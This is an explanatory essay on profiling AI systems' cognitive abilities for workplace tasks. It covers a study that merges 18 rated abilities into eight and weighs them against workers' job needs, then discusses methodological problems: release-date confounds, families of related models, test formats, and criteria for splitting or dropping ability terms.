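In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues revised a list of 18 abilities from cognitive science before using it. Following the method of ADeLe, they had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate each of about 19,500 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability it demanded.

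The two raters hardly agreed about attention and self-control, or about remembering to do something later, so the team dropped both. It then merged abilities that tended to be needed for the same questions. The last column of the table gives the average estimate for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, where higher is better.

| Final ability | Formed from | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | Unchanged | 5.59 |
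| Social cognition | Empathy; understanding other minds | 4.08 |
| Language | Unchanged | 4.02 |
| Integrating information | Working memory; flexibility; metacognition; pattern recognition | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | Unchanged | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulation | Planning; memory for skills; imagining outcomes; spatial reasoning | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; seeing what things are useful for | 1.22 |
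| Object permanence (knowing that unseen things still exist) | Unchanged | 0.29 |

The differences between rows need to be interpreted cautiously, because the team did not assume that level 3 is equally hard for every ability.

The merging is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was based on what the questions required, not on any AI system's scores. The procedure merged planning and spatial reasoning because questions that required one usually required the other. If every test of buttoning a shirt also required conversation, the same procedure would merge dexterity with speech. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that distinct abilities can appear together in questions. Their eight abilities are the ones that can be separated using this set of questions, and better questions might make it possible to separate more.

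The team then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for the main activities in their jobs, and combined the answers with the AI profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash ranked second for each. The other four were close together, though GPT-4o mini led them at building rapport. Researching, administration and analysing data looked the most promising to hand over to AI after the team accounted for each activity's importance.

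The eight abilities were little more help than a single ranking in choosing a system, since the same system won everywhere. They were more useful for showing where it was weak. Nobody has yet checked the predictions against results at work, and Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose what to try first, not as chances of success. A trial in real offices would be the next step in correcting the list. If Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at scheduling despite its high planning score, for instance, the tester would have a reason to divide planning again.

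### The effect of the tests and models included

These results all depend on which models the researchers grouped together. Suppose that skill at conversation is unrelated to skill with buttons among robots built in any one year, but that this year's robots beat last year's at both by three times the typical spread (the standard deviation) within a year. If a researcher tests equal numbers from both years, the two skills will correlate at about 0.69, and she will find a general factor that only reflects progress over time. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in his leading factor, so part of the general factor in language models may have arisen this way.

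Another problem is that many entries on public leaderboards are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues warn that counting these as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose 4,000 models belong to 50 families of 80, and scores within a family correlate at 0.9. For estimating an average, they provide only as much information as 4,000 / (1 + 79 × 0.9), or about 55, unrelated models. Ilić and Gignac cut their collection from 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. Researchers who test people can usually avoid the problem by not recruiting many members of the same family.

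Factor analysis of AI scores, like that of people's scores, misses any ability that none of the tests requires. Burnell and colleagues' 2023 study included no creative writing, and Kearns used only multiple-choice questions. None of these studies tested moving a body or speaking aloud. Prunty and colleagues deliberately left physical abilities off their list, but their 18 activities include using tools and machines by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at that too, although the questions were mostly text. Its score may partly reflect an ability to plan how to use a drill, but it doesn't measure the ability to hold one.

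### When to split or drop a capacity term

A list can improve only if some result would count against its entries. For "speaking", a tester could measure how well a few hundred independently built voice systems read aloud, converse and do mental arithmetic. If reading aloud predicts conversation no better than arithmetic does, she should consider splitting the term. The case for splitting would be stronger if training that improved either reading aloud or conversation left the other unchanged. It would be stronger still if separate scores for the two predicted success at a new task, such as taking orders in a noisy café, better than one combined score.

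She should test each ability in more than one format before concluding that its term is poorly defined. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same puzzles with and without a choice of eight answers. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.560 to 0.385 when it had to write its own answer, while GPT-5's rose from 0.540 to 0.605. If scores for "reasoning" correlate only in multiple-choice tests, they may reflect skill at eliminating wrong options.

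The opposite result would be a reason to merge two entries if keeping them apart never improves a prediction. Zhu's results are a reason not to merge too early, because abilities that look like one factor can still carry separate information. A tester should drop a term only if it adds nothing to her predictions, or if raters still can't agree which tasks require it after she rewrites its definition. Prunty and colleagues had good practical reasons to leave out attention, but two AI raters disagreeing about one set of instructions does not show that machines lack it.

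The tester should also set her thresholds beforehand, since she could otherwise keep almost any term on the list by adjusting them after seeing the results. Zhu predicted that allowing for release date would reduce the leading factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and he reported that the prediction had failed.

The data needed to check "moving" in this way are only starting to become available. The household robot contest scores every entry on 100 tasks, so a researcher could see whether scores on tasks that need a steady grip correlate with each other, and whether they also correlate with scores on tasks that need careful steering. She would need many more independently built robots than one contest attracts, including some with legs.
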